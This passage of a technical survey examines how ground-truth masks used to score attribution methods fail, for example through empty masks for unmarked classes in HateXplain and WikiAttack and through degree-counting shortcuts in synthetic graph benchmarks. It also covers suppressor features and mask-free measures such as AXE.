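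Keeping A as the target class for all three strips is a better solution. The B does not affect this classifier's A score, so the correct attribution on the B strip is ten zeros, which matches the empty mask. The stored masks therefore mark everything that supports class A, but they are incomplete for the more usual question of what supports the predicted class. A builder can make this clear by recording each mask's target class and adding a code to every empty mask, such as "nothing to mark" or "not annotated".

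### Comments with and without personal attacks

WikiAttack is a data set of comments by Wikipedia editors, labeled for whether each contains a personal attack. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, added masks to 1,089 of the comments by asking 40 undergraduates to highlight whatever they considered a personal attack. About four students read each comment, and the mask contains the words that most of them highlighted.

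The instructions gave the students no way to mark evidence that a comment is harmless. One comment reads "makes sense . have a good one ." A classifier might well use the friendly ending as evidence for "no attack", but the comment's mask is empty, so an explainer that highlights those words gets no credit.

Some masks in the "no attack" class contain marked words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, report that marked words make up less than 5% of comments in this class on average, compared with 35% of the comments with attacks. The likely reason is that different people made the labels and the masks. Crowd workers had labelled the comments in an earlier project, and the students sometimes saw an attack where the crowd workers had not. Such marks are evidence against the comment's label, like the marked rings of a three-ring molecule in the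 ring-counting task.

Carton, Rathore and Tan tested how well the human masks describe a classifier, using two measures that are common in research on text. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class given the whole text, p(m) the probability given only the marked words, and p(x∖m) the probability given only the rest:

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1-\max(0,\;p(x)-p(m)) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \max(0,\;p(x)-p(x\setminus m))$$

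A good mask should score high on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With an empty mask, x∖m is the whole text, so comprehensiveness is 0 for every classifier. Sufficiency then depends only on how far the probability drops when the classifier receives an empty text instead of the whole comment. The classifier, a language model called RoBERTa, predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so one friendly comment with an empty mask has a sufficiency of 0.971. This is why the "no attack" class had the higher average sufficiency of the two classes, even though it has very few marks.

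Carton, Rathore and Tan correct for the classifier's default by rescaling sufficiency so that an empty mask gets 0 and a mask that fully preserves the prediction gets 1. After rescaling, the "no attack" class scored much lower than the class with attacks. Comments with empty masks get 0 by definition, whatever the classifier does. The friendly comment drops from 0.971 to 0, and neither score measures whether the students marked it correctly.

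### Hateful, offensive and normal posts

HateXplain, by Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), has the same gap. The data set contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority vote set the label. Annotators then highlighted the words that justified the label, but only in posts that the majority had called hateful or offensive. These posts have about 5.5 highlighted words on average.

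| Class | Posts | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 5,935 | yes |
| Offensive | 5,480 | yes |
| Normal | 7,814 | no |
| Undecided (three different votes) | 919 | left out of the analysis |

A normal post can contain evidence that it is normal. Mathew and colleagues searched for posts using a list of words common in abuse, so many of the normal posts presumably contain such a word in a harmless context. Their example is a sentence that begins "I love my" and ends with a slur used affectionately, which a poor classifier might label hateful. The opening words are a good reason to label the sentence normal, but HateXplain has no mask that could include them. A normal post may also contain words that one annotator found hateful, but nobody marked those words if the other two voted "normal".

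Majority voting can even produce an empty mask for a hateful post. If three annotators each highlight a different word, no word has a majority. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares majority masks with two alternatives. One marks every word that any annotator chose, and the other scores each word by how many annotators chose it. Both keep the highlights that a majority vote would discard.

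### How later work dealt with the normal posts

Researchers have used HateXplain's masks for training as well as for testing. The usual method adds a training penalty that pushes the network's attention weights towards the marked words. These weights control how much each word contributes to the next layer. After training, the researcher reads them as an attribution. The researcher must also decide where the attention should go in a post without marks.

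Mathew and colleagues give every word of a normal post the same target weight, 1 divided by the number of words. This treats all 7,814 normal posts as null instances. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, instead switch the penalty off for normal posts:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[y>0]\;\mathbf{1}\Big[\textstyle\sum_i r_i>0\Big]\;\ell_{\text{attention}}$$

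Here y is 0 for a normal post, r_i is 1 if word i is marked, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The bold 1s equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second condition skips offensive and hateful posts whose masks are empty. This approach seems more defensible because it doesn't treat missing marks as evidence of which words matter.

It also came with much better scores. One measure counts an explanation as a match if the words it shares with the mask make up more than half of all the words in either. On this measure, the network of Eilertsen and colleagues scored 0.539, compared with 0.120 for the attention of the corresponding network by Mathew and colleagues. But the two networks also differ in the form of the penalty and the layer it acts on, so the treatment of normal posts may explain little of the gap. A fair test would compare networks that differ only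 in how they treat normal posts.

Merging classes is another option. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) combines the hateful and offensive posts into one class of 11,415 "detrimental" posts. This removes the difficult boundary between those two classes, but the other 7,814 posts, 41% of the total, still have no marks.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, remove the offensive posts from most of their experiments because these posts and their marks overlap too much with the hateful ones. They keep the normal posts for training and testing the classifier but score explanations only for the hateful class. One of their classifiers had an accuracy of 84.8%, with similar accuracy in both classes, so it called roughly 15% of normal posts hateful. A moderator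 would most need an explanation for these false alarms, but the benchmark has no mask for them. An empty mask would not help much, because if the classifier reacted to a harmless word, a faithful explainer should highlight that word, and the empty mask would count this as an error.

### Tweets with everything marked

Resck and colleagues also use a collection of positive, negative and neutral tweets with marks on the words that carry the sentiment. They describe the neutral class as lacking marks and leave it out of their main experiments. In a footnote, they add that neutral tweets do have marks, which usually cover the whole tweet.

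A full mask is as uninformative as an empty one, but it raises scores instead of lowering them. AUROC is undefined because it has no unmarked words to compare with. Precision is 1 at every rank, so the precision-recall area is 1 for any explainer, including a random one. Relevance mass is also 1 for any positive attributions. Resck and colleagues score explanations by precision-recall area, so every fully marked tweet would have added a perfect score to the average. Dropping the class avoids this, but then the explainer is never tested on a tweet without clear sentiment.

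Masks can also differ between classes without being empty or full. In e-SNLI, a collection of about 569,000 pairs of short texts, the classifier decides whether a snippet supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Carton, Rathore and Tan found that marks cover close to 40% of the words when the snippet supports the claim but only 16% when it does neither. This makes sense because a neutral pair lacks the information that would settle the question. If the snippet is "a man sits on a couch" and the claim is "the man is waiting for a friend", an annotator can mark "waiting for a friend", but nothing in the snippet corresponds to it.

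Comprehensiveness was fairly even across the three classes, so the few marked words in neutral pairs still affected the classifier's predictions, and the shorter masks are not necessarily worse. But shorter masks lower the precision-recall area of an uninformative explainer, from about 0.40 on supporting pairs to 0.16 on neutral ones, and a real explainer could score lower on neutral pairs for that reason alone.

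### Molecules with marks in one class

Ten of the 15 OpenGraphXAI tasks have marked explanations for only one class, and the results table of Fontanesi and colleagues has no rows for the unmarked classes. Across these ten tasks, 14,452 of 29,423 molecules (49%) have no marks, counting a molecule once for each task that includes it.

The rule that defines these tasks gives the unmarked class no pattern, but the program that builds them doesn't check whether something else in the molecules predicts that class. One of the ten tasks, foxtrot, uses the NCI109 collection and marks only class 1. Two of the two-pattern tasks, delta and echo, use the same collection, and for those tasks the program found patterns for class 0. Some of foxtrot's unmarked molecules probably contain one of these patterns, and a network could learn to use it. An explainer that highlights the pattern would then correctly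 show what the network uses, even though the mask is empty.

The choice of class can make a large difference to the published score. In the five tasks with marks in both classes, class activation mapping has an average AUROC of 0.91 on the better class of each task and 0.71 on the worse. In the ten tasks with marks in only one class, its average is 0.90. The two groups of tasks use different data, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a network that learns the marked pattern and treats the other class as the default would produce the same result, because the benchmark doesn't score the default class, where explanations are weakest.

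A benchmark builder can change the reason a mask is empty by filtering the dataset, as with mutagenicity data, which record whether a molecule causes genetic mutations in bacteria. Chemists have identified groups of atoms that tend to make a molecule mutagenic. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* uses five of these groups, including NO₂ and NH₂, and keeps only the molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of the groups, leaving 1,768 of the original 4,337.

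Without this filter, a mutagenic molecule might have none of the five groups, and its mask would be empty because nobody had marked the real cause. A harmless molecule might have an NO₂ group, and marking it would make no sense as an explanation of "harmless". The filter removes both kinds, so every remaining harmless molecule has an empty mask because it lacks all five groups. This removes 59% of the data, including every molecule that shows the five groups are an imperfect guide to mutagenicity. The harmless class could also have patterns of its own, such as a group that makes mutations less likely, and the benchmark doesn't mark those.

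*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* turns each attribution into a set by taking the top quarter of the parts, then computes the Jaccard index between this set and the mask. When the mask is empty, the two have nothing in common, so the index is 0 for every explainer. If the average includes harmless molecules, they lower every explainer's score by the same proportion and make the differences between explainers look smaller.

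### How a mask gives away the class

When only some classes have marks, the presence or absence of a mask gives information about the class. In HateXplain, a program could ignore the text and label every post without marks normal and every post with marks hateful. If all the hateful and offensive posts have non-empty masks, the program would be right for 13,749 of the 19,229 posts with a majority label, or 71.5%. The most accurate network that Mathew and colleagues trained reached 69.8% by reading the posts. If the hateful and offensive posts were merged into one class, the program would classify every post correctly.

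Marking explanations for only some classes does no harm if researchers use the masks only to score finished explanations, but it matters if a network receives the masks or texts edited using them. Carton, Rathore and Tan, for example, also train classifiers on the marked words alone. On WikiAttack, such a classifier could do well just by detecting whether its input contains any words.

Attention training is a less obvious case. The network never receives the mask as an input, so it cannot use the mask to classify new posts. But under the scheme of Mathew and colleagues, it learns to spread its attention evenly over normal posts and to concentrate it in the others, which requires some information about the class. The shape of the attention then partly reflects the decision, so it is weaker evidence about what led to the decision.

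Carton, Mei and Resnick encountered the leak while training a network to find every attack in a comment. One part of their network selects words, and a second part classifies the comment from the selected words only. A third part, the adversary, is trained to classify the comment from the words left over. If it succeeds, the selection is taken to have missed an attack, and training penalises the first part. But the adversary can also succeed by classifying from the gaps, because a comment with blanked-out words probably contained an attack, whatever the remaining words are.

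They solve this by swapping masks between comments. They sort each training batch from the least to the most attacking comment, then replace the masks of about half the comments with masks from the opposite end of the list. Harmless comments then often have gaps and attacking ones often have few, so the gaps no longer reveal the class.

They also decide in advance what an empty selection means by fixing a constant in the final layer at −2.94, so that the network gives a comment with no selected words a 5% probability of being an attack. This makes selecting nothing the right explanation of "no attack" for this network by design. They note that this wouldn't work for tasks without a natural default, such as rating beers from reviews.

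The F1 score of the selected words against the students' marks rose from 0.44 to 0.49 with the fixed default, and to 0.53 when the adversary was added. The average student scored 0.55 against the majority of the other students. Carton, Mei and Resnick did not report results for the adversary without the swapping, so we don't know how much the leak would have lowered the score.

A benchmark builder can use a similar trick to find out whether an unmarked class has evidence of its own. In the three-class strips, with every letter equally likely to be in any cell, the builder replaces each marked A with a special symbol, ×. A new classifier trained on these strips can get every one right, because × now identifies class A. The builder then puts a × in one random cell of every B strip and every "neither" strip. The A strips and the "neither" strips now look alike, but nine out of ten B strips still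 contain their B, so the best possible accuracy falls to 63%. Because almost all the B strips are still recognisable, the builder knows that class B has a pattern that its empty masks fail to mark.

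## Whether the classifier uses the pattern the benchmark marks

Benchmarks that score attributions against masks mostly rely on the argument that the classifier must use the pattern because the pattern is the only thing in the data that separates the classes and the classifier is accurate on new inputs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* makes this argument more carefully than most. Its filled and empty shapes appear on the same kinds of background in every class, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. The trained networks reach about 99% accuracy on the test images, which they could not do by recognising backgrounds.

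The argument can still fail in several ways. Another feature of the data may separate the classes just as well as the pattern does. The classifier may need only part of the pattern. It may also use unmarked parts that carry no information about the class on their own but make the pattern easier to detect. This can happen even with the shape images, because a network can only find an outline by comparing it with the pixels around it, and can only tell an empty circle from a filled one by using the pixels inside.

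### Counting links instead of finding shapes

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi and colleagues trained three networks on each of four graph data sets. Two of them, a graph isomorphism network and a graph convolution network, pass messages through a stack of trained layers. The third is recurrent and repeats one message-passing step whose weights keep their initial values. All the networks classified every training, validation and test graph correctly. But on three of the data sets, the average degree (the average number of links per node) is enough to classify the graphs just as well.

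| Data set | Class 0 contains | Class 1 contains | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | no shape | a grid | 1.87 to 1.93 | 2.20 to 2.40 |
| BA-2Motifs | a ring | a house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | a grid or a house | both | 2.06 to 2.30 | 2.34 to 2.50 |
| HouseColors | a blue house | a green house | 2.03 to 2.35 | 2.03 to 2.35 |

The average degrees for BA-2Motifs follow from how the graphs are built. The random part is a tree of 20 nodes and 19 links, and one more link attaches a five-node shape. A ring adds five links, for a total of 25 links on 25 nodes. Every link has two ends, so the average degree is 2 × 25/25 = 2.00. A house adds six links, which gives 2 × 26/25 = 2.08.

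The same calculation explains the other ranges. A tree of N nodes has an average degree of 2 − 2/N, and a graph of N nodes that includes a grid has 2 + 6/N, so the BA2grid classes fall on opposite sides of 2 whatever the size of the graph. In GridHouse, the average degree is 2 + 2/N with a house, 2 + 6/N with a grid and 2 + 10/N with both. A threshold works here only because the graphs are similar in size. A graph of 60 nodes with both shapes would have an average degree of 2.17 and be misclassified.

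The average degree is also easy for a network to compute. All nodes in these three data sets have the same input feature, so adding up the neighbours' features gives each node its number of links, and averaging over the nodes gives the average degree.

To find out which networks did this, Fontanesi and colleagues made a second mask. It contains the nodes with more than three links, because these pull the average up towards class 1. They then scored the same explanations against both masks. Each cell below gives the AUROC for the original mask of shapes, followed by the AUROC for the mask of well-connected nodes:

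| Data set | Network | Class activation mapping | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | recurrent | 0.806, 1.0 | 0.808, 1.0 |
| BA2grid | graph isomorphism | 0.954, 0.822 | 0.863, 1.0 |
| BA2grid | graph convolution | 1.0, 0.731 | 0.904, 0.952 |
| BA-2Motifs | recurrent | 0.769, 1.0 | 0.776, 1.0 |
| BA-2Motifs | graph isomorphism | 0.911, 0.812 | 1.0, 0.412 |
| BA-2Motifs | graph convolution | 0.843, 0.965 | 0.893, 0.958 |
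| GridHouse | recurrent | 0.696, 1.0 | 0.777, 0.987 |
| GridHouse | graph isomorphism | 0.903, 0.847 | 0.834, 1.0 |
| GridHouse | graph convolution | 0.953, 0.9 | 0.823, 1.0 |

The evidence is clearest for the recurrent network, whose class activation scores rise to 1.0 on all three data sets, so it almost certainly relied on the number of links. On HouseColors, where average degree does not help with classification, both explainers scored at least 0.947 against the original mask for every network.

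The evidence from integrated gradients is weaker. Its scores rise in eight of the nine rows, including rows where the class activation scores fall for the same network. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest this happens because the gradient is larger at well-connected nodes when all input features are equal. The exception is the graph isomorphism network on BA-2Motifs, where the integrated gradients score drops from 1.0 to 0.412. Since the scores usually rise, this drop is a strong sign that the network had found the shapes. It is harder to tell which pattern the graph convolution network used on the same data, because both explainers fit the second mask better.

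The two masks overlap very little. Each node of a house has two or three links within the house, so only the node attached to the background can have more than three. The rest of the second mask consists of hubs in the random background. Two networks with perfect accuracy can therefore have almost opposite correct explanations.

A builder can avoid this shortcut by choosing patterns with the same number of nodes and links. The house pairs well with a shape in which two nodes are each linked to the same three others. Both shapes have five nodes and six links, with three links at two of the nodes and two links at the other three. If the builder attaches both shapes to the background in the same way, the network cannot tell them apart by counting links. It has to use their structure, for example whether the two best-connected nodes are neighbours, as they are in the house but not in the other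 shape.

This removes only the shortcuts that the builder has thought of. Fontanesi and colleagues warn that even simple synthetic tasks may have other correct explanations that nobody knows about. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), the original paper on the tetromino images, gives the warning some support. It found that explanations from different kinds of network could differ vastly, even though the class-related features were known by design.

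### When part of the pattern is enough

A network can also rely on the right pattern without using all of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) studies BA-Shapes, a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 houses attached. The task is to classify each node as the top of a house, a shoulder (where a wall meets the roof), a bottom corner or none of these. The usual ground-truth mask is the whole house.

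They gave a trained network only a piece of the graph around a node and recorded its prediction and the entropy of its output, which is higher when the network is less certain. For left shoulders, the network nearly always predicted the right class from the whole house, but it also did so from just the roof triangle or just the square below it, with similarly low entropy. For top nodes, the house barely helped. The average entropy was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with the node alone.

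Himmelhuber and colleagues propose a motif search, which tries several candidate pieces on the trained network and uses the best one as the mask. The mask then depends on the network, as it should. The search is less suitable for shoulder nodes, because the triangle and the square work about equally well there. If either is enough, marking only the better one would penalise an explainer for finding the other.

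Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, approached the problem from the other side and looked for wrong patterns that a network treats as right. Their method generates a graph G that the network assigns to a chosen class c with high confidence. In simplified form, it maximises

$$s_c(G)+\mu\,\cos\!\big(h(G),\bar h_c\big)$$

where s_c is the network's score for the class, h(G) is its internal summary of the graph, and h̄_c is the average summary of the training graphs in that class. The second term, weighted by μ, keeps the generated graph similar to real ones.

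One of Wang and Shen's data sets has five classes, one for each of four motifs and one for graphs with no motif. Every node has one of five colours. A network trained on it had a test accuracy of 0.9964. For the class House-X, a house with both diagonals of its square filled in, the method generated a graph that did not contain the motif, yet the network gave it a probability of 1. Wang and Shen guessed that the network was checking how many neighbours of other colours each coloured node had, not how the nodes were connected. They found eight wrong motifs that would pass such a check and attached each of them to the same 5,000 background graphs. Depending on the wrong motif, the network classified between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs as House-X, or 66% overall. With the true motif, it classified 4,990 as House-X.

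Test accuracy had not revealed this because the test graphs did not include such near misses. AUROC against the mask might not reveal it either. On a real House-X graph, the network responds to the coloured nodes of the motif, so an explainer that highlights them gets a high score, even though the network's rule is much looser than the builder's. The problem would be visible only on a graph with one of the false motifs. That graph's mask would be empty, so an explainer that correctly showed why the network misclassified the graph would be penalised.

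Wang and Shen also discuss bias attribution, a problem raised in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021), a critique of benchmarks for graph networks. A network may predict a class because of its constant terms rather than anything in the input, in which case scores for the parts of one input can't explain the prediction. Wang and Shen suspected this in a network trained on MUTAG, a set of molecules with mutagenicity labels. The graph they generated for "mutagenic" had five NO₂ groups, while the one for "not mutagenic" had no special pattern, yet the network gave each a probability of 1 for its class. This result is consistent with the one-detector problem.

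Classifiers in such work are not always highly accurate. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for testing explainers on graph networks, lists accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00 for the study by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer. At 0.81, about one prediction in five is wrong, so accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier uses the marked pattern.

### Features that help without predicting the class

The smoothed images in XAI-TRIS contain suppressors, the unmarked features that a classifier can use to cancel noise in the marked ones. In the two-feature model that Clark and colleagues analyse, x₁ is the class signal (+1 or −1) plus noise, and x₂ is noise alone. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier is, up to a constant factor,

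$$f(x)=x_1-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

and it predicts +1 when f(x) is positive. If the noises are correlated at all, the weight on x₂ is not zero.

With both standard deviations at 1 and c = 0.8, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time. Using x₂ as well raises this to 95%. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the classifier to use x₂, which the mask leaves out. High accuracy here is evidence that the classifier uses something besides the marked feature, which reverses the usual reasoning.

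For a single input, the suppressor can determine the prediction. Take x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1, with true class +1. The classifier computes −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, which gives the correct class. Replacing x₂ with its average of 0 changes the result to −0.2, which gives the wrong class. The deletion effects are −0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, so an explanation that describes the classifier perfectly gets an AUROC of 0 against a mask that contains only x₁.

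Clark and colleagues regard credit for a suppressor as a mistake. This makes sense if the reader wants to learn about the world and so needs a data-true explanation. A doctor who reads that x₂ was the main reason for a diagnosis may wrongly conclude that x₂ is a sign of the disease. But someone who wants to know how the classifier will behave when x₂ is mismeasured needs a model-true explanation, which gives x₂ credit even though that is an error under the mask.

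Their study tested whether whitening the data before training would solve the problem. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They also tried partial regression, a related technique that replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from all the others. In the two-feature model, the best classifier still puts weight on the second feature after each of the four true whitening methods, and only partial regression brings that weight to zero.

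With the numbers above, partial regression turns x₁ into x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is already the best classifier, so adding the second feature doesn't improve it. But the new first feature still contains x₂. The suppressor is now used in preparing the data rather than in the classifier, so an explainer applied to the classifier cannot show it.

On the images, the order of the methods was almost reversed. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels one after another from the top left, helped least. The three methods that came close to the scores on unsmoothed backgrounds all leave weight on the suppressor in the two-feature model. Better scores after whitening are therefore not good evidence that the classifiers had stopped using the background. Clark and colleagues themselves conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection. (They also required a test accuracy of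 only 80%, which leaves plenty of room for classifiers that have not learned the shapes well.)

### Replacing the marked part

A more direct check is to change the pattern and see whether the prediction changes. Proszewska and colleagues replaced the marked atoms in B-XAIC with carbon, kept the old labels and ran the trained network again:

| Pattern | F1 on original molecules (%) | F1 after replacement (%) |
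|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.80 | 0.00 |
| Phosphorus | 99.91 | 0.86 |
| Halogens | 99.97 | 0.18 |
| Indole | 99.33 | 8.55 |
| Substructures linked to false positives in screening | 94.02 | 39.63 |

The result is very clear for the first three rows. The network no longer classifies a molecule as a boron compound once its boron atom is removed, so the network was not relying only on other atoms that often accompany boron.

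An indole has eight carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, so replacing its atoms with carbon changes only the nitrogen. The drop in the indole row therefore shows that the network depends on the nitrogen, but not that it uses the other eight atoms in the mask. A better test would also break the rings or move the nitrogen to a different position.

In the last row, an F1 of 39.63% means that the network still classifies roughly a quarter of the altered positive molecules correctly, if precision and recall were about equal before the change and the negative molecules stayed the same. The network may be responding to the rings and bonds of the original pattern, which remain after the replacement, or to something outside the mask.

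Proszewska and colleagues left out the two ring tasks because swapping elements does not remove a ring. The check matters most for these tasks, because a network can count rings without finding them, by subtracting the number of atoms from the number of bonds and adding one. Breaking a bond in a ring would not help, since both counts would change by the same amount. The counts differ only for molecules in separate pieces, which the data set does not contain. If five rings are spread over two unconnected fragments, the formula gives four, which is below the threshold for the positive class. A researcher could give the network such pairs of fragments and see whether it classifies them as positive.

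The second check in B-XAIC uses unfamiliar molecules. On compounds from ZINC, a different database, the network scored between 98% and 100% on the atom and indole tasks, 99% on ring counting, 93% on large rings and 84% on the screening substructures. The large-ring figure may mean little, because only about 6% of B-XAIC molecules have a large ring. If the percentage is accuracy and ZINC is similar, a network that always answered "no" would do as well. Proszewska and colleagues also generated random combinations of atoms, half of them with the pattern, and the network scored at least 98% on boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole. This test is useful because the molecules make no chemical sense, so they lack whatever normally accompanies the pattern in real drugs. They did not run it on the other three tasks.

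They then rescored the explainers on correctly classified molecules only. On the two tasks they report, nearly all scores changed by 0.06 or less, so the network's mistakes do not account for the explainers' poor results. But a correct prediction can still rest on a shortcut. The choice of network also appears to matter on the four tasks with larger patterns, where networks with better F1 scores tended to get better explanations, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.93. On the three single-atom tasks there was hardly any relationship. The paper acknowledges that there is no full guarantee that the network relies only on the intended substructure.

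All tests of this kind have a weakness that Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe as a distribution shift. The altered inputs differ from the network's training data, and that difference alone may change its output. An approach called ROAR deals with this by retraining the network on altered data, but the retrained network is no longer the one whose explanations are being evaluated.

### Starting from the model

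If a researcher sets a network's weights by hand, the researcher knows which features it uses. Lee and colleagues give this as the main reason for XAI-Units, in which most of the tabular data sets come with a hand-built network. Setting the weights by hand avoids what they call the blame problem, where a trained network's explanation scores badly and the cause could be either the explainer or the network.

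Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, some features cancel the effect of others, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug for fever. In another, a value of zero is important, as with a heart rate of zero. In a third, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. Lee and colleagues used the benchmark to find a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an explainer.

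Knowing the network does not always determine the correct scores, though. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a category k is 0 and a weight of 3 when k is 1. For the input x = 2 and k = 1, the output is 6. Relative to a reference in which both are 0, the deletion effects are 6 for x and 4 for k, while the Shapley values are 4 and 2. Lee and colleagues supply no true attributions for general Boolean formulas, even though their networks follow those formulas exactly.

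Tests on hand-built networks also provide little evidence of how well explainers work on the untidy solutions that training produces. An alternative is to keep the trained network and derive the ground truth from it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this by removing parts of artificial bird images, and Himmelhuber and colleagues do it with a motif search. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) applies the same standard to the edges of a graph. Deriving masks from a model requires choosing a definition of contribution, which gives an advantage to explainers built on the same definition.

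### The case against fixed masks

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to masks on principle. They argue that an explanation describes a particular model, so a measure of its quality should not always rank the same explanation highest when the model changes. They call this requirement model relativism. A mask that depends only on the input violates it, because the correct explanation is then the same for every classifier.

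The follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies this to Rashomon sets, which are collections of models that make similar predictions in different ways. The three networks that Fontanesi and colleagues trained on BA2grid are an example, since all were perfectly accurate but at least one relied on the number of links. Scoring against a fixed mask favors the same explanation for all three.

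Part of the critique concerns the measures, not the masks. For a linear model with two features, researchers often use the model's weights as the right answer. Rawal and colleagues point out that common measures compare only the order and signs of the scores, so they grade an explanation the same whether the weights are (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98), even though these models are very different. But the right answer here does change with the model, and comparing the sizes of the scores would reveal the difference.

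They propose a measure called AXE that needs no mask. It works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores in the explanation of an input.
2. Find the k other inputs in the data set that are most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the classifier's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input and report how often the prediction is right.

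Suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the classifier outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. An explanation that ranks the first feature highest scores near 1, because points with similar values of that feature have the same output. An explanation that ranks the second feature highest scores about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on deceptive classifiers. These used a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to make decisions, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that two popular explainers would attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. In all ten cases, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that identified the protected attribute. Two measures based on changing the input did so in only half of their 20 comparisons.

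AXE uses only the data, the classifier's outputs on the data and the explanations, so two classifiers with identical outputs get identical AXE scores for the same explanation, however differently they work. On BA-2Motifs, where every network classifies every graph correctly, AXE could not distinguish a network that finds houses from one that counts links. AXE can separate models whose predictions differ, but it fails to meet the requirement of model relativism when models reach the same predictions in different ways, which is the situation that makes masks unreliable.

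Proszewska and colleagues' defence of masks does not require the masks to be right for every model. They describe B-XAIC as a unit test, which in software engineering is a small check with a known answer. If an explainer cannot recover a simple rule that the model demonstrably uses, they argue, there is no point in trying it on harder problems. This argument seems good for the boron task, where replacing one atom reverses the prediction and an explainer that ranks other atoms higher has plainly missed something. It is much weaker for ring counting, where nobody has shown that the network uses the marked atoms. A mask is therefore only as good a test as the evidence that the classifier uses the pattern it marks.

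Passing a unit test is also less informative than failing one. *XAI-TRIS* found that popular explainers often did no better than edge detectors, which use the image and ignore the classifier. An edge detector could pass a unit test in which the pattern has sharp outlines.

### Networks that select their own explanation

In the graph version of a self-explaining network, a component called the extractor selects a small part of the input as the explanation, and a second component predicts the class from that part alone. This design seems to avoid the whole problem by forcing the network to use the part it shows.

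*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that the nodes an extractor selects as the explanation may not be the ones it used to work out the class. Suppose that every graph contains the same few nodes, at least one for each class. The extractor can work out the class from the rest of the graph and then select the node that stands for that class. The second component can then predict the class from the selected node alone. For several popular designs, this solution achieves the best possible loss, so training does not penalize it.

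In one example, each graph has red and blue nodes, and its class depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which don't affect the class. The network's extractor selects the green node as the explanation if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

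Deletion effects make this problem worse. For example, the extractor might select green for a graph with 12 red nodes, 8 blue nodes and one green node. Without the green node, the second component gets no valid code and returns 0.5, so the score of the predicted class falls from 1 to 0.5. Removing a single red node doesn't change the score, because red nodes still outnumber blue ones, so the green node appears to be the only one that matters.

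Azzolin and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce such solutions, although they chose settings that favour very small explanations. On the coloured graphs, two of the three designs they tested selected green and violet nodes in published examples while classifying at least 98% of the graphs correctly. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, the SMGNN design had an accuracy of 86.8% but highlighted bits of background, and its explanations had an average AUROC of 0.43 against the digit. Another design, GSAT, had an accuracy of 94.7% and an AUROC of 0.83. SMGNN's low AUROC is fair, since a patch of background cannot show which digit is in the picture.

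A test can detect the problem without a mask by keeping the explanation in place, removing many combinations of the other parts and finding the largest change in the output. In the example with 12 red nodes, removing five of them while keeping the green node leaves 7 red and 8 blue, and the prediction flips. The test flagged 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations of digits and 2.4% of GSAT's. It may reject a good explanation if the reduced graph is too unlike the training data, and it cannot detect an explanation that includes too much. On a set of film-review sentences, for example, GSAT returned the whole sentence every time, and the test flagged none of its explanations.

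## What each scheme measures, and why scores should be reported by class

None of the three schemes can test all five things an evaluator may want to know about an explainer: whether it finds the pattern, whether its explanation changes with the target class, whether it highlights parts of null instances, whether it gets the sign of the evidence right, and whether it works equally well for every class.

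| Quantity | Per-class | Deciding-pattern | Partial-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | every class | mainly the positive class | marked classes only |
| Change with the target class | yes, on inputs with two patterns | change of sign only | no |
| False highlights on null instances | no | yes, under a presence rule | only if an empty mask means "nothing to mark" |
| Sign of the evidence | on inputs with two patterns | yes, if both classes contain copies | positive evidence only |
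| Comparison between classes | yes, if the patterns are equally easy to find | weak | no |

A per-class scheme tests localisation in every class because every input has a marked pattern. A deciding-pattern scheme tests it best in the positive class, since any marked copies of the pattern in negative inputs are usually evidence against the negative class. A partial-coverage scheme marks patterns in only some classes, so it can't test localisation in the others.

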